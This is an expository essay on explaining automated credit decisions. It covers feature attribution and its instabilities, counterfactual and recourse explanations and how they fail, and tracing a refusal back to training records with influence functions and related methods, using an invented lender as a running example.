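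Grouping also removes detail the applicant may need. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* combines card balance, credit limit and the ratio between them into one group called revolving credit. The number for this group can't show whether the balance is too high or the limit too low. An applicant could pay down a high balance, but a low limit may be the bank's own decision or an error in the file.

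A letter can also omit an important reason when the lender splits a joint effect between features. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting an error in the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor, and the letter gives the applicant no reason to check that figure.

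Ranking features by what happens when each one changes alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are, changing only one doesn't remove the penalty. Neither feature would appear as a reason, even though together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule, and I think they are right that the choice of rule has to depend on the letter's purpose.

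### Correlated features and proxies

Attributions are less reliable when features carry similar information. In Nair and colleagues' model, the number of credit inquiries over 12 months is the second most important feature, while the number of card inquiries over 24 months is the least important. Nair and colleagues suspect that the strong correlation between the two partly explains this gap. A model can make almost the same predictions by relying on either feature, so chance differences in training may determine which one receives the higher attribution.

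*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports results from 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The relative order of the two features was unstable in 23% of feature pairs. When the training and test data also varied, the figure rose to 37%.

Correlation also causes problems when the program fills in absent features. If it keeps an applicant's card balance but takes the credit limit and the ratio of balance to limit from someone else, the three numbers are no longer consistent. The model then scores a person who cannot exist, and its output may be meaningless. Treating the three as one group avoids this, though combinations across groups can still be implausible.

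A proxy is a feature that stands in for another trait, sometimes one the model never received. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are recent immigrants, who have lived at their address for three years on average, while the others have lived at theirs for nine. The groups are otherwise alike, and the model isn't given immigration status. Recent immigrants still score 0.6 lower on average, because each year at an address adds 0.1 to the score.

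If the refused applicant is a recent immigrant, the table of attributions shows −0.40 for years at address and nothing for immigration status. This is correct, because the formula doesn't use immigration status. Even if an analyst added it to the list of features, its attribution would be zero as long as the program filled in absent features independently, because changing immigration status would never change z.

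The result is different if the program fills in absent features from people who share the applicant's known values, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition. Learning that the applicant is a recent immigrant lowers the expected z by 0.30 if nothing else is known, but doesn't change it if the two years at the address are already known. Averaging the two orders gives −0.15 for immigration and leaves −0.25 for years at address. A lender that has to state which factors it scored needs the version that gives −0.40 to years at address and zero to immigration. The other version is more informative for an auditor looking for discrimination, though comparing the two groups' average scores would be simpler.

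Neither calculation shows whether the lender has a good reason to use years at address. The feature might predict repayment equally well within each group, or it might help mainly because it separates the groups. Finding out requires data on the trait, which lenders often don't collect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points to methods that test how sensitive a model is to a concept defined by people. According to the book, these methods can detect a proxy for caste without a caste label for each person.

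### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

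Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For each pair of methods, they measured how many top features the two shared and whether those features had the same rank and sign. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, and another, the standard German Credit dataset, covered 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several people. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, possibly because more features allow more rankings.

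Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that methods based on plain slopes agreed with each other, as did integrated gradients and a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value, but the two groups disagreed. The same split appears in the invented model, where credit use ranks first by slope and the missed payment ranks first by comparison with the average applicant. Both rankings are correct answers to different questions, so an analyst who sees them differ need not look for an error.

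More recent work on credit data mostly compares SHAP with LIME:

- On German Credit, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) finds that several versions of SHAP have the same ten top features. LIME shares six of them.
- Pratama and Tseng used 32,581 loan applications and a model with 17 inputs. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation was only 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
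- *XALIGN* (2026) compares Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME. All three had a positive effect for the youngest applicants. For several middle and older age groups, Tree SHAP and LIME had a negative effect, while Kernel SHAP was close to neutral.

Two random selections of ten features from 17 inputs would share about six, so sharing eight is less impressive than it sounds. Pratama and Tseng also report that the attribution for income is positive for about half of applicants and negative for the rest. They count this as instability, but I doubt that it is a defect. When a method compares people with an average, the sign should vary because some people have incomes above the average and some below.

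A method is harder to defend when its explanation of the same decision changes from run to run. LIME creates its altered copies at random, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) finds that its results for the same person vary 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's do. But SHAP's results also vary when it uses a random background sample. Hwang and colleagues explained the same model's predictions five times, drawing a new background sample of 100 people each time. For one type of neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Results for the same type of model were much steadier on German Credit, where the usual top feature came first in 96–97% of runs. Even there, two runs explaining one confident refusal had no top-three feature in common.

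Small chance differences in the background sample can change which feature is reported as the main reason for a decision. In the invented application, the missed payment has an attribution of −0.64 relative to the average applicant, and credit use has −0.60. A background sample of 100 people would contain about 20 with a missed payment. If it happened to contain 26, the attribution for the missed payment would shrink to −0.59 and credit use would become the main reason.

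A lender can avoid such reversals by using the same sample every time, but then the result depends on which sample it picked. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background data as a few typical people made repeated runs agree much more closely. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, 78–90% of the resulting explanations had top three features that differed substantially from those based on the full training data. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much it varies.

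Practitioners have no settled way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry data scientists pairs of such explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used a rule of thumb, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

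## Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

A counterfactual explanation describes inputs for which the model would have given a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a person with an annual income of £30,000 doesn't get a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Anyone who can run the model can check such an explanation by entering the changed inputs. Unlike feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation doesn't divide the score among the features, which different attribution methods do differently.

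According to Wachter and colleagues, such a statement can help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The lender doesn't have to disclose the model or describe its internal calculation. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result may be a sufficient explanation.

### The nearest input with a different result

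Many changes would reverse a refusal, including an income of a million euros. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one. With x for the person's inputs, x′ for the altered inputs, f for the model and y′ for the wanted result, their program solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term grows as the model's output for the altered inputs, x′, gets further from the wanted result, y′, and d is the distance between the altered inputs and the person's own. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The search resembles training, except that it changes the inputs and keeps the weights fixed.

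The distance has to combine changes in euros, percentages and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between one person's value and the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

An extra €10,000 then counts as a small change if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. Adding up squared changes spreads the adjustment over every feature. With plain squared distances, the invented applicant would be told that approval required using 38% of the credit limit and having missed 0.97 payments.

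Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the plain squared distance raised the grade average to 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4, because it counted one grade point the same as one exam point. The MAD distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 33.5. Both answers also changed the student's race to white. The student can't act on that, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race.

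### Four true explanations of one refusal

The invented applicant has a z of 1.0 and needs 1.386. Suppose the MADs among the lender's applicants are 12 for income (in thousands of euros), 0.15 for the share of the limit used and 3 for years at the address. Most applicants have missed no payment, so the MAD for missed payments is zero. The program can't divide by zero, so it uses the standard deviation, 0.4, instead.

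| What would have been different | z | Distance | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 50, not 40 | 1.40 | 0.83 | Earn more |
| 37% of the limit used, not 50% | 1.39 | 0.87 | Use less credit |
| Six years at the address, not two | 1.40 | 1.33 | Wait |
| No missed payment | 1.80 | 2.50 | Check the file for a mistake |

All four statements are true. A program that shows only the nearest counterfactual would show the applicant the one about income, which is only slightly nearer than the one about credit use. If incomes varied a little less, with a MAD of 10, the distance for income would be 1.0 and the program would show the one about credit use instead.

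*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) makes this point about competing lenders. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, and neither figure measures how hard the change is for a particular person. The decision-maker picks the distance measure, so it also picks which true statement the person sees. In the table, the missed payment comes last, as it did in the comparison with narrowly approved applicants, so the nearest counterfactual would not include it either.

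### Limiting the advice to what people can do

For recourse, a counterfactual is useful only if the person can bring it about. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search among permitted changes:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is the change and A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. For example, education can only increase, the number of credit cards must be a whole number, and age cannot change. For a linear model such as the invented one, the program either finds the easiest permitted change or proves that none exists. After each solution, it can rule out that combination of features and search again, which produces a list of alternatives that Ustun and colleagues call a flipset.

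Some people have no recourse. In a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues traced this to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They point out that a developer could replace it with a feature that records only recent defaults, so that a default would stop counting after a time.

The training data also affect how hard recourse is. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same data without anyone under 35. They measured the difficulty of recourse as the largest shift in percentile rank a person would need in any one feature. For young adults, the median was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A shift of 0.66 could mean moving from the 20th percentile of a feature to the 86th. Both models approved the same share of applicants, so a lender that looked only at its approval rate would have missed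 the difference.

Someone still has to decide which changes count as possible. In that experiment, Ustun and colleagues treated everything except age and number of dependents as changeable. The resulting list for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, which would have improved the score but is not something a lender would want to suggest in a letter.

Restricting the search also removes information that people need to contest a decision. A genuine missed payment cannot be undone, so a recourse program would leave it off the invented applicant's list, and the applicant would lose the clue to a possible mix-up. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations limited to easy changes can hide a decision's dependence on race and leave people believing that they controlled the outcome. The law student's counterfactual was informative because the program was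 allowed to change race. A lender that wants to support both recourse and contestation needs two lists, one of changes the applicant could make and one of recorded facts that would have reversed the decision if they were wrong.

### When one change causes another

Suppose the applicant follows the advice about income and moves to another city for a job that pays €50,000. The years at the address fall from two to zero, so z is 1.5 + 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.8 + 0 = 1.2, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was true only if nothing else changed.

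A knock-on effect can also make recourse easier. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The ordinary counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the balance rises too.

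Karimi and colleagues calculate this with a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what the equations leave unexplained about this person. Saving 30% of $75,000 gives $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance has some other source.
2. Apply the action, here a salary of $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

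The program then searches for the action that takes the least effort and whose full consequences lead to approval. In a test on 50 people from the German Credit data, advice taken directly from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than causal advice for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. Under its own assumptions, the causal method can't require more effort, so only the size of the gap is informative. Karimi and colleagues estimated the equations by fitting straight lines to the data and then treated them as true. If the equations are wrong, the advice that takes less effort might not lead to approval. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the full causal model is often unavailable and that recourse can't be guaranteed without it.

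### How often advice stops working

A person may need months to follow the advice, and the lender may change its model in the meantime. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to stop working because it is chosen to lie just past the threshold. Three of the four changes in the table bring z to 1.39 or 1.40. If the lender raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 (z = 1.45), all three fall short.

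In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured the effect of eight kinds of model change, such as retraining on resampled data, starting from different random weights or changing the network's size. They trained five neural networks on one of their four datasets, which covers 8,291 home-equity credit customers. For each network, they computed advice for 250 people with an unfavourable prediction, then checked that advice against 200 altered versions of the network.

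After the models changed, advice from the method of Wachter and colleagues still worked in only 52.1% of cases. The changes were small, and even the most disruptive kind altered just 4.9% of predictions on average across the four datasets. But people who follow the nearest counterfactual end up close to the threshold, where small changes in the model are most likely to alter the decision.

Robust recourse methods look for advice that stays valid after such changes. One, RobX, tests whether the model's output stays favourable when the suggested inputs vary slightly. If it doesn't, RobX moves the suggestion towards a real past case that passes the test.

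| Method, home-equity credit data | Advice that still worked | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual (Wachter and colleagues) | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| RobX, standard setting | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.37 |

RobX's advice was reliable, but it required changes more than twice as large. APΔS, which tests the advice against small random changes to the network's weights, seems to avoid this problem. On a breast cancer dataset, however, only 58.5% of its advice remained valid after the model changed. Its guarantee covers small shifts in the weights, and a newly trained network can differ by far more. Kostrzewa and Zięba recommend reporting results separately for each kind of model change, which is useful to a lender that knows how it updates its model. They did not test for features that people can't change, so some of the robust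 advice may be impossible to follow.

Published claims about these methods also need checking. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) bring together 27 recourse methods and note that earlier collections did not systematically test whether their versions reproduced the original results.

Even if the model stays fixed, applicants' circumstances can change over time. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, give inflation and seasonal loan interest as examples. In their simulations, existing robust methods failed more often as the trend in the data grew stronger. Their own method performs better, but it needs a good forecast of how the data will change.

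Advice can also fail because other people follow it. Suppose an employer interviews the four best of ten applicants, and the six rejected ones all raise their scores exactly to the old cut-off. The original four still score at least as high, so the six gain little or nothing. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) simulated this on four real datasets and two artificial ones, with the scoring model unchanged. When everyone who could reach the old cut-off did so, their acceptance rate was hardly better than if nobody had acted.

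Higher targets worked better but required more effort. On one dataset of Californian incomes, when Jabbari increased the maximum effort per person sixfold, acceptance among those initially rejected rose from 9.6% to 51.4%. The problem is most serious for things in limited supply, such as jobs, university places and social housing. A lender with a fixed threshold and enough money, by contrast, can approve everyone who reaches it.

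### Changing the score without becoming a better risk

Suppose the applicant owes €2,000 on cards with a combined limit of €4,000. Paying off €520 would reduce the share of the limit used to 37%. Persuading the card companies to raise the combined limit to about €5,400 would do the same. The model treats the two changes alike, but after the second the applicant still owes €2,000.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many people take the second route. In its example, a company that screens software engineers has learned that a master's degree and frequent activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, predict skill. Studying for a degree helps people become skilled, but GitHub activity is mainly an effect of skill, and free tools can fake it. Once enough applicants use these tools, the activity no longer predicts skill,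 the retrained model gives it less weight, and those who followed the advice face rejection again.

The safeguard is to change the goal of the search. Counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse both look for the cheapest way to obtain a favourable prediction. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action after which the person would probably be qualified:

minimise cost(x, a), subject to P(qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

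where do(a) means that the person carries out action a, and t is the required probability.

König and colleagues compared the approaches in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. They retrained the model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactuals or causal recourse. For those who had followed improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates stayed the same in every setting.

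These numbers show how bad the problem can get but don't estimate how common it is, because König and colleagues deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, and every rejected person in the simulation acted on the advice. They are still right that lenders should recommend only actions that improve the applicant's real prospects, since this protects both lender and applicant. Following this recommendation requires knowing which features are causes. For the invented lender, paying off debt probably makes repayment more likely, but it is much less clear that staying longer at one address does.

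### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, and the "principal reasons" in American refusal letters, depend on assumptions that their advocates rarely examine:

- **A change in a feature corresponds to an action.** "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or finding another job, and each affects the other features differently.
- **The training data show which changes are comparable.** Distances based on how much people differ from one another leave out what a change would cost this person in money, time or effort.
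- **The decision stands apart from the rest of life.** Someone who needs better health insurance will not stay in a job just to improve a credit score. A raise, on the other hand, is worth having whatever the lender thinks of it.
- **The model is stable, consistent in direction and limited to yes or no.** A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so a person could overshoot. And a loan has an interest rate, so the advice that leads to an expensive loan may differ from the advice that leads to a cheap one.

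A lender can choose whether to describe the route to a loan that suits the applicant best or the one that earns the lender the most, and the applicant may never notice the choice. Tailoring the advice properly would require knowing about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because lenders would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their autonomy. They propose that decision-makers disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the person's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

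A simpler response, which Wachter and colleagues already recommended, is to show several different counterfactuals and let the person choose. The invented applicant could receive all four lines of the table and would know better than the lender whether a raise is likely or whether they actually missed the payment. Real models have many more features, so the lender would still select which alternatives to show.

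Interactive tools let people enter values themselves. Barocas and colleagues mention the score simulator of Credit Karma, an American personal finance company. Before accepting the job in another city, the applicant could use such a tool to check how it would affect the result, by entering both an income of 50 and zero years at the address. The applicant could also find combinations that no list included, such as waiting one year and using 40% of the limit, which gives a z of 1.4.

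Companies object that enough answers reveal the model, which they fear would allow copying and manipulation. Two lines of the invented table already show that four more years at an address count about as much as €10,000 of income, so one year counts about as much as €2,500. Copying is a weak reason for secrecy where a company already publishes its points, as SCHUFA does. Manipulation is a more serious worry for features like the credit limit, which people can change without becoming more likely to repay.

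Giving the applicant several counterfactuals or a simulator does not protect them if the model later changes. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have argued for the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that whoever makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model is different by then. This would put the risk of retraining on the lender, which decides when to retrain. The wording of the promise would matter. A lender that promised approval at 37% of the limit would have to accept an applicant who reached that figure only by obtaining a higher limit. It would do better to promise approval to an applicant who pays off €520 within six months, takes on no new debt and misses no further payment.

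## Tracing a decision to training data

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations use only the trained model. If the weight of −0.8 on missed payments came from faulty records of old loans, neither would reveal it. To find out, someone has to go back to the training data and establish its provenance, including who the past borrowers were, how they got into the data and who recorded whether they repaid. They also have to address the separate question of attribution, which is how much each of those borrowers influenced this applicant's score.

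A lender may know how its training data were collected or which records influenced a decision, but not both. For example, it may know that its data cover loans from 20 branches between 2018 and 2023 but not which of those loans mattered for a particular applicant. Even a lender with a list of the most influential loans may not know whether the branches recorded defaults correctly.

### Removing one past borrower

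The direct way to measure a past borrower's influence is to delete that person's record, retrain the model and see how the applicant's score changes. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a simpler method that sorts past borrowers into groups with similar features, as a decision tree does. A new applicant's estimated probability of repaying is the share of past borrowers in the matching group who repaid. In the refused applicant's group, seven of the ten past borrowers repaid, so the estimate is 0.70. The threshold is still 0.80, so the lender refuses the application.

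One of the three recorded defaults is a clerical error, and that borrower in fact repaid.

| Change to the training data | Calculation | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/10 | 0.70 | Refused |
| Delete a borrower who repaid | 6/9 | 0.67 | Refused |
| Delete the false default | 7/9 | 0.78 | Refused |
| Correct the false default | 8/10 | 0.80 | Approved |

Correcting the false record reverses the decision because it replaces a default with a repaid loan. Deleting the record only removes the default, which isn't enough. Most attribution methods estimate the effect of deletion, so a lender that relied on one would wrongly conclude that the error made no difference.

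Deleting either of the two genuine defaults also gives 0.78. The lender can therefore use the calculation to narrow the search to three loan files, but not to tell which one is wrong.

### Influence functions

Retraining once for every past borrower takes too long with a large dataset. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews a shortcut that statisticians developed in the 1970s and that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It uses only the trained model to estimate the effect of deleting a record from the training data.

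Training looks for the weights θ̂ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts the outcome of past borrower z. At the lowest point, the slope of the average loss is zero. If borrower z now gets a small extra weight ε, the slope there becomes ε × ∇L(z, θ̂). The gradient ∇L lists how much z's loss changes with each of the model's weights. The weights then shift until the slope is zero again:

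H × (shift in θ) + ε × ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as the weights move. Deleting one of n borrowers takes away a weight of 1/n, so ε is −1/n, and solving for the shift gives

θ̂ without z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. The last step is to work out what this shift does to the case in question. Researchers usually look at the loss on a test case whose outcome they know:

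influence of z = −∇L(test case, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The ᵀ turns the first gradient into a row, so the product is a single number. More weight on z would make the prediction for the test case worse if this number is positive and better if it is negative.

A refused applicant has no known outcome, so the model's loss on that applicant can't be computed. One can instead look at the change in the model's output (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*). If f(x) is the applicant's score, deleting a training example z changes it by about (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss, θ̂ is the fitted parameters, H is the Hessian of the average training loss at θ̂, and the gradients are taken with respect to the parameters at θ̂.

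In the group of ten, the only weight is the estimate itself, 0.70. If the loss is half the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for default), the gradient for a default is 0.70 and H is 1. Deleting a default should then raise the estimate by 0.70/10 = 0.07, to 0.77, which is close to the 0.78 that retraining gave.

In the lender's original model, a logistic regression, a past borrower's gradient is the predicted probability of repayment minus the actual outcome, multiplied by the borrower's features. A borrower whose outcome the model predicted well has little influence, while one who defaulted despite a predicted repayment probability of 95% has a lot. Developers use these differences in influence to look for wrong labels, since a mislabelled borrower's recorded outcome tends to be far from the prediction. But the outcome can also be far from the prediction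 when the label is correct, as when a reliable customer loses a job and defaults.

The Hessian H has one entry for each pair of weights, so a neural network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and programs have to approximate the product H⁻¹∇L without writing H out. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. Developers often stop training a neural network earlier, and its loss can have many low points, so H may have no usable inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of an approximate H to make the calculation stable, but this also changes the result.

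### Data Shapley, TRAK and training trajectories

Deleting one record at a time can miss an influence that two records share. Suppose a model copies the outcome of the most similar past borrower, and two identical records are the closest match. Deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both might reverse the decision. Data Shapley avoids this problem by applying the Shapley calculation to past borrowers instead of features, so the two records share the credit.

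Exact values are impossible to calculate for more than a few records. In-Run Data Shapley collects approximate values during a single training run, but Nautiyal (2026) points out in *Traceprop* that the method needs the cases it will explain before training begins. Lenders train their models before most applicants apply, so they would have to save copies of the model during training and replay the run from them, which uses up much of the time the method was meant to save.

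TRAK treats a trained network as if it were linear near its final weights. It compresses each training example's gradient into a short list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are. It then uses these lists to estimate the effect of deleting training examples. Users usually repeat this for several trained models and average the results.

Training-trajectory methods follow the course of training. A network learns in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. The method TracIn adds up, over these steps, how closely an example's gradient matched the gradient of the case in question. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study a more exact version, which estimates what would have happened if example z had been left out of step s:

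change in loss ≈ ηₛ × ∇L(case, θ at the end)ᵀ × [product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over later steps t] × ∇L(z, θ at step s)

Here I is the identity matrix, Hₜ is the Hessian for the batch at step t, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The last gradient describes how z changed the weights, and each factor in the square brackets describes how one later step weakened or redirected that change.

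### How well the estimates match retraining

*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) defines two tests that researchers use to check attribution methods against real retraining. For the leave-one-out test, they delete single examples, retrain the model, and correlate the effects the method predicted with the actual ones. For the linear datamodeling score, they retrain on many random subsets of the data, add up the method's scores for the examples in each subset, and correlate these totals with the retrained models' outputs. In both tests, a correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

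Ma and Nyarko's method, which they found at least as good as the strongest alternatives, reached 0.49 on the subset test and 0.02 on the leave-one-out test for the same small image network. Its scores were useful for estimating the effect of large changes to the data, but almost useless for estimating the effect of one record. An applicant who wants to know whether one mislabelled loan caused a refusal needs the single-record estimate.

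Chance in training is probably a large part of the reason. Developers start a network from random weights and feed it examples in random order, so the same data can produce different models, and the difference may be bigger than the effect of one example. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores also vary with this randomness, and proposes comparing the distribution of results over training runs with and without the example. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues take a similar approach in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), and find examples that drastically change the distribution without necessarily changing its average. A past borrower's record could therefore make an applicant's result vary more between training runs without making a refusal more likely on average. The same randomness also produces equally accurate models that disagree about one person. The lender's logistic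 regression normally has a single best set of weights, so its influence scores don't depend on this randomness.

Deng and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving an example out of one training step and keeping the rest of the run the same, including the order of the data. They then compared the predicted and actual rankings of the examples. They also tested a corrected formula, because the standard one assumes plain gradient descent, while developers now mostly train with AdamW, which adapts the size of each step.

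| Model | Learning rate | Standard formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | Highest tested | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | Lowest tested | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 (language model) | Lowest tested | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (language model) | Highest tested | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (language model) | Lowest tested | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much. The formula approximates each training step by a straight line, and the approximation gets worse as a higher learning rate makes the steps larger. A correlation of 0.84 under one training setup is therefore no evidence that the same method works on a lender's model.

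Even when training involves no randomness, influence functions can underestimate the effect of deleting examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained logistic regressions on images, emails and sounds, deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, and retrained. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect when the data had many features relative to examples, as in one set of dog and fish pictures with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples. The standard formula ignores the change in the Hessian when an example is deleted. The rescaled version divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the fit depends on that example. In the group of ten, h is 0.1, so the rescaled estimate is 0.07/0.9, or 0.078, exactly the change that retraining produced.

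The error grows when several records go at once:

| Defaults deleted | Retraining | Influence functions | Rescaled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Both formulas add up the effects of single deletions. But each deletion makes the group smaller, which gives the remaining borrowers more weight. Tailor and colleagues note that simple addition ignores these interactions and can count near-duplicates more than once. A lender that discovers a batch of wrongly recorded loans would therefore do better to retrain the model than to add up scores.

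The invented lender's model has only five weights and was presumably trained on thousands of loans, so influence functions should work well for single borrowers. Nautiyal's results were also better for simple models. The subset score was between 0.62 and 0.88 on tabular data with models such as logistic regression, and 0.64 on a small language model trained from scratch. On a larger language model that had already learned most of what it needed before fine-tuning, no method scored above about 0.07. Nautiyal thinks such a model hardly depends on any one fine-tuning example, so there is little influence to detect.

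Nautiyal also deliberately mislabelled some examples and used influence scores to find them. A mislabelled example ranked above a correctly labelled one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking the examples by the size of their gradients, which requires no attribution method, gave exactly the same result.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that attribution methods beat chance even when the scores came from untrained networks with random weights. TRAK did best, and averaging over more networks improved its results. I take this to mean that the scores partly measure how similar two examples are, regardless of what the model has learned. A list of influential examples may therefore be more fairly described as "these past borrowers resemble you" than as "these past borrowers caused your refusal".

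### What dataset documentation leaves out

An attribution method can only score people who are in the training data. Finding out who is missing, or how the outcomes in it were decided, requires information about where the data came from.

Dataset documentation typically gives the source of the data, the period they cover, the number of records, the meaning of each column and the cleaning steps. Software can also log which versions of the dataset and code produced a model. Nautiyal tries to connect such records with attribution by estimating which of several source tables a prediction mainly relied on. On two public loan datasets, the method scored 0.57 and 0.67, where 1 would mean always picking the right table, compared with 0.52 and 0.62 for a simpler calculation.

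Nautiyal's software also exports a report for compliance with the AI Act. The report's key fields on the training data are the source file, the row numbers and the processing steps. An applicant could learn from it that row 4,821 of "credit_scores.csv" mattered to the decision, but not how the borrower in that row got into the file or who decided that the loan had gone bad.

Both omissions can hide a bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) separates label bias, where the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong, from selection bias, where the sample over- or under-represents some groups. Suppose some of the lender's branches let struggling customers pause their payments and others didn't. Only customers of the stricter branches would reach 90 days late, so the label "default" would partly measure branch policy. Describing the column as "90 days past due" would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the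 difference in policy.

Refused applicants are the main selection problem in lending, because they have no repayment outcome. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, and 100 earlier applicants had similar features. The lender approved 20 of them and 16 repaid, so the repayment rate in the training data is 80%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 80 refused applicants would have repaid, to 96%, if all of them would have. The loan data cannot narrow this range. The old loan officers may have picked the 20 for good reasons that they never recorded, in which case 80% is too high for the whole group. Or they may have refused people who were more likely to repay than those they approved, in which case 80% is too low.

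Some lenders fill the gap by estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference, but the estimates are only as good as the assumptions behind them. A lender could instead approve a small random sample of applicants below the threshold and see who repays, which costs money but produces real outcomes. Documentation that doesn't state which method the lender used, if either, lacks information that applicants near the threshold need.

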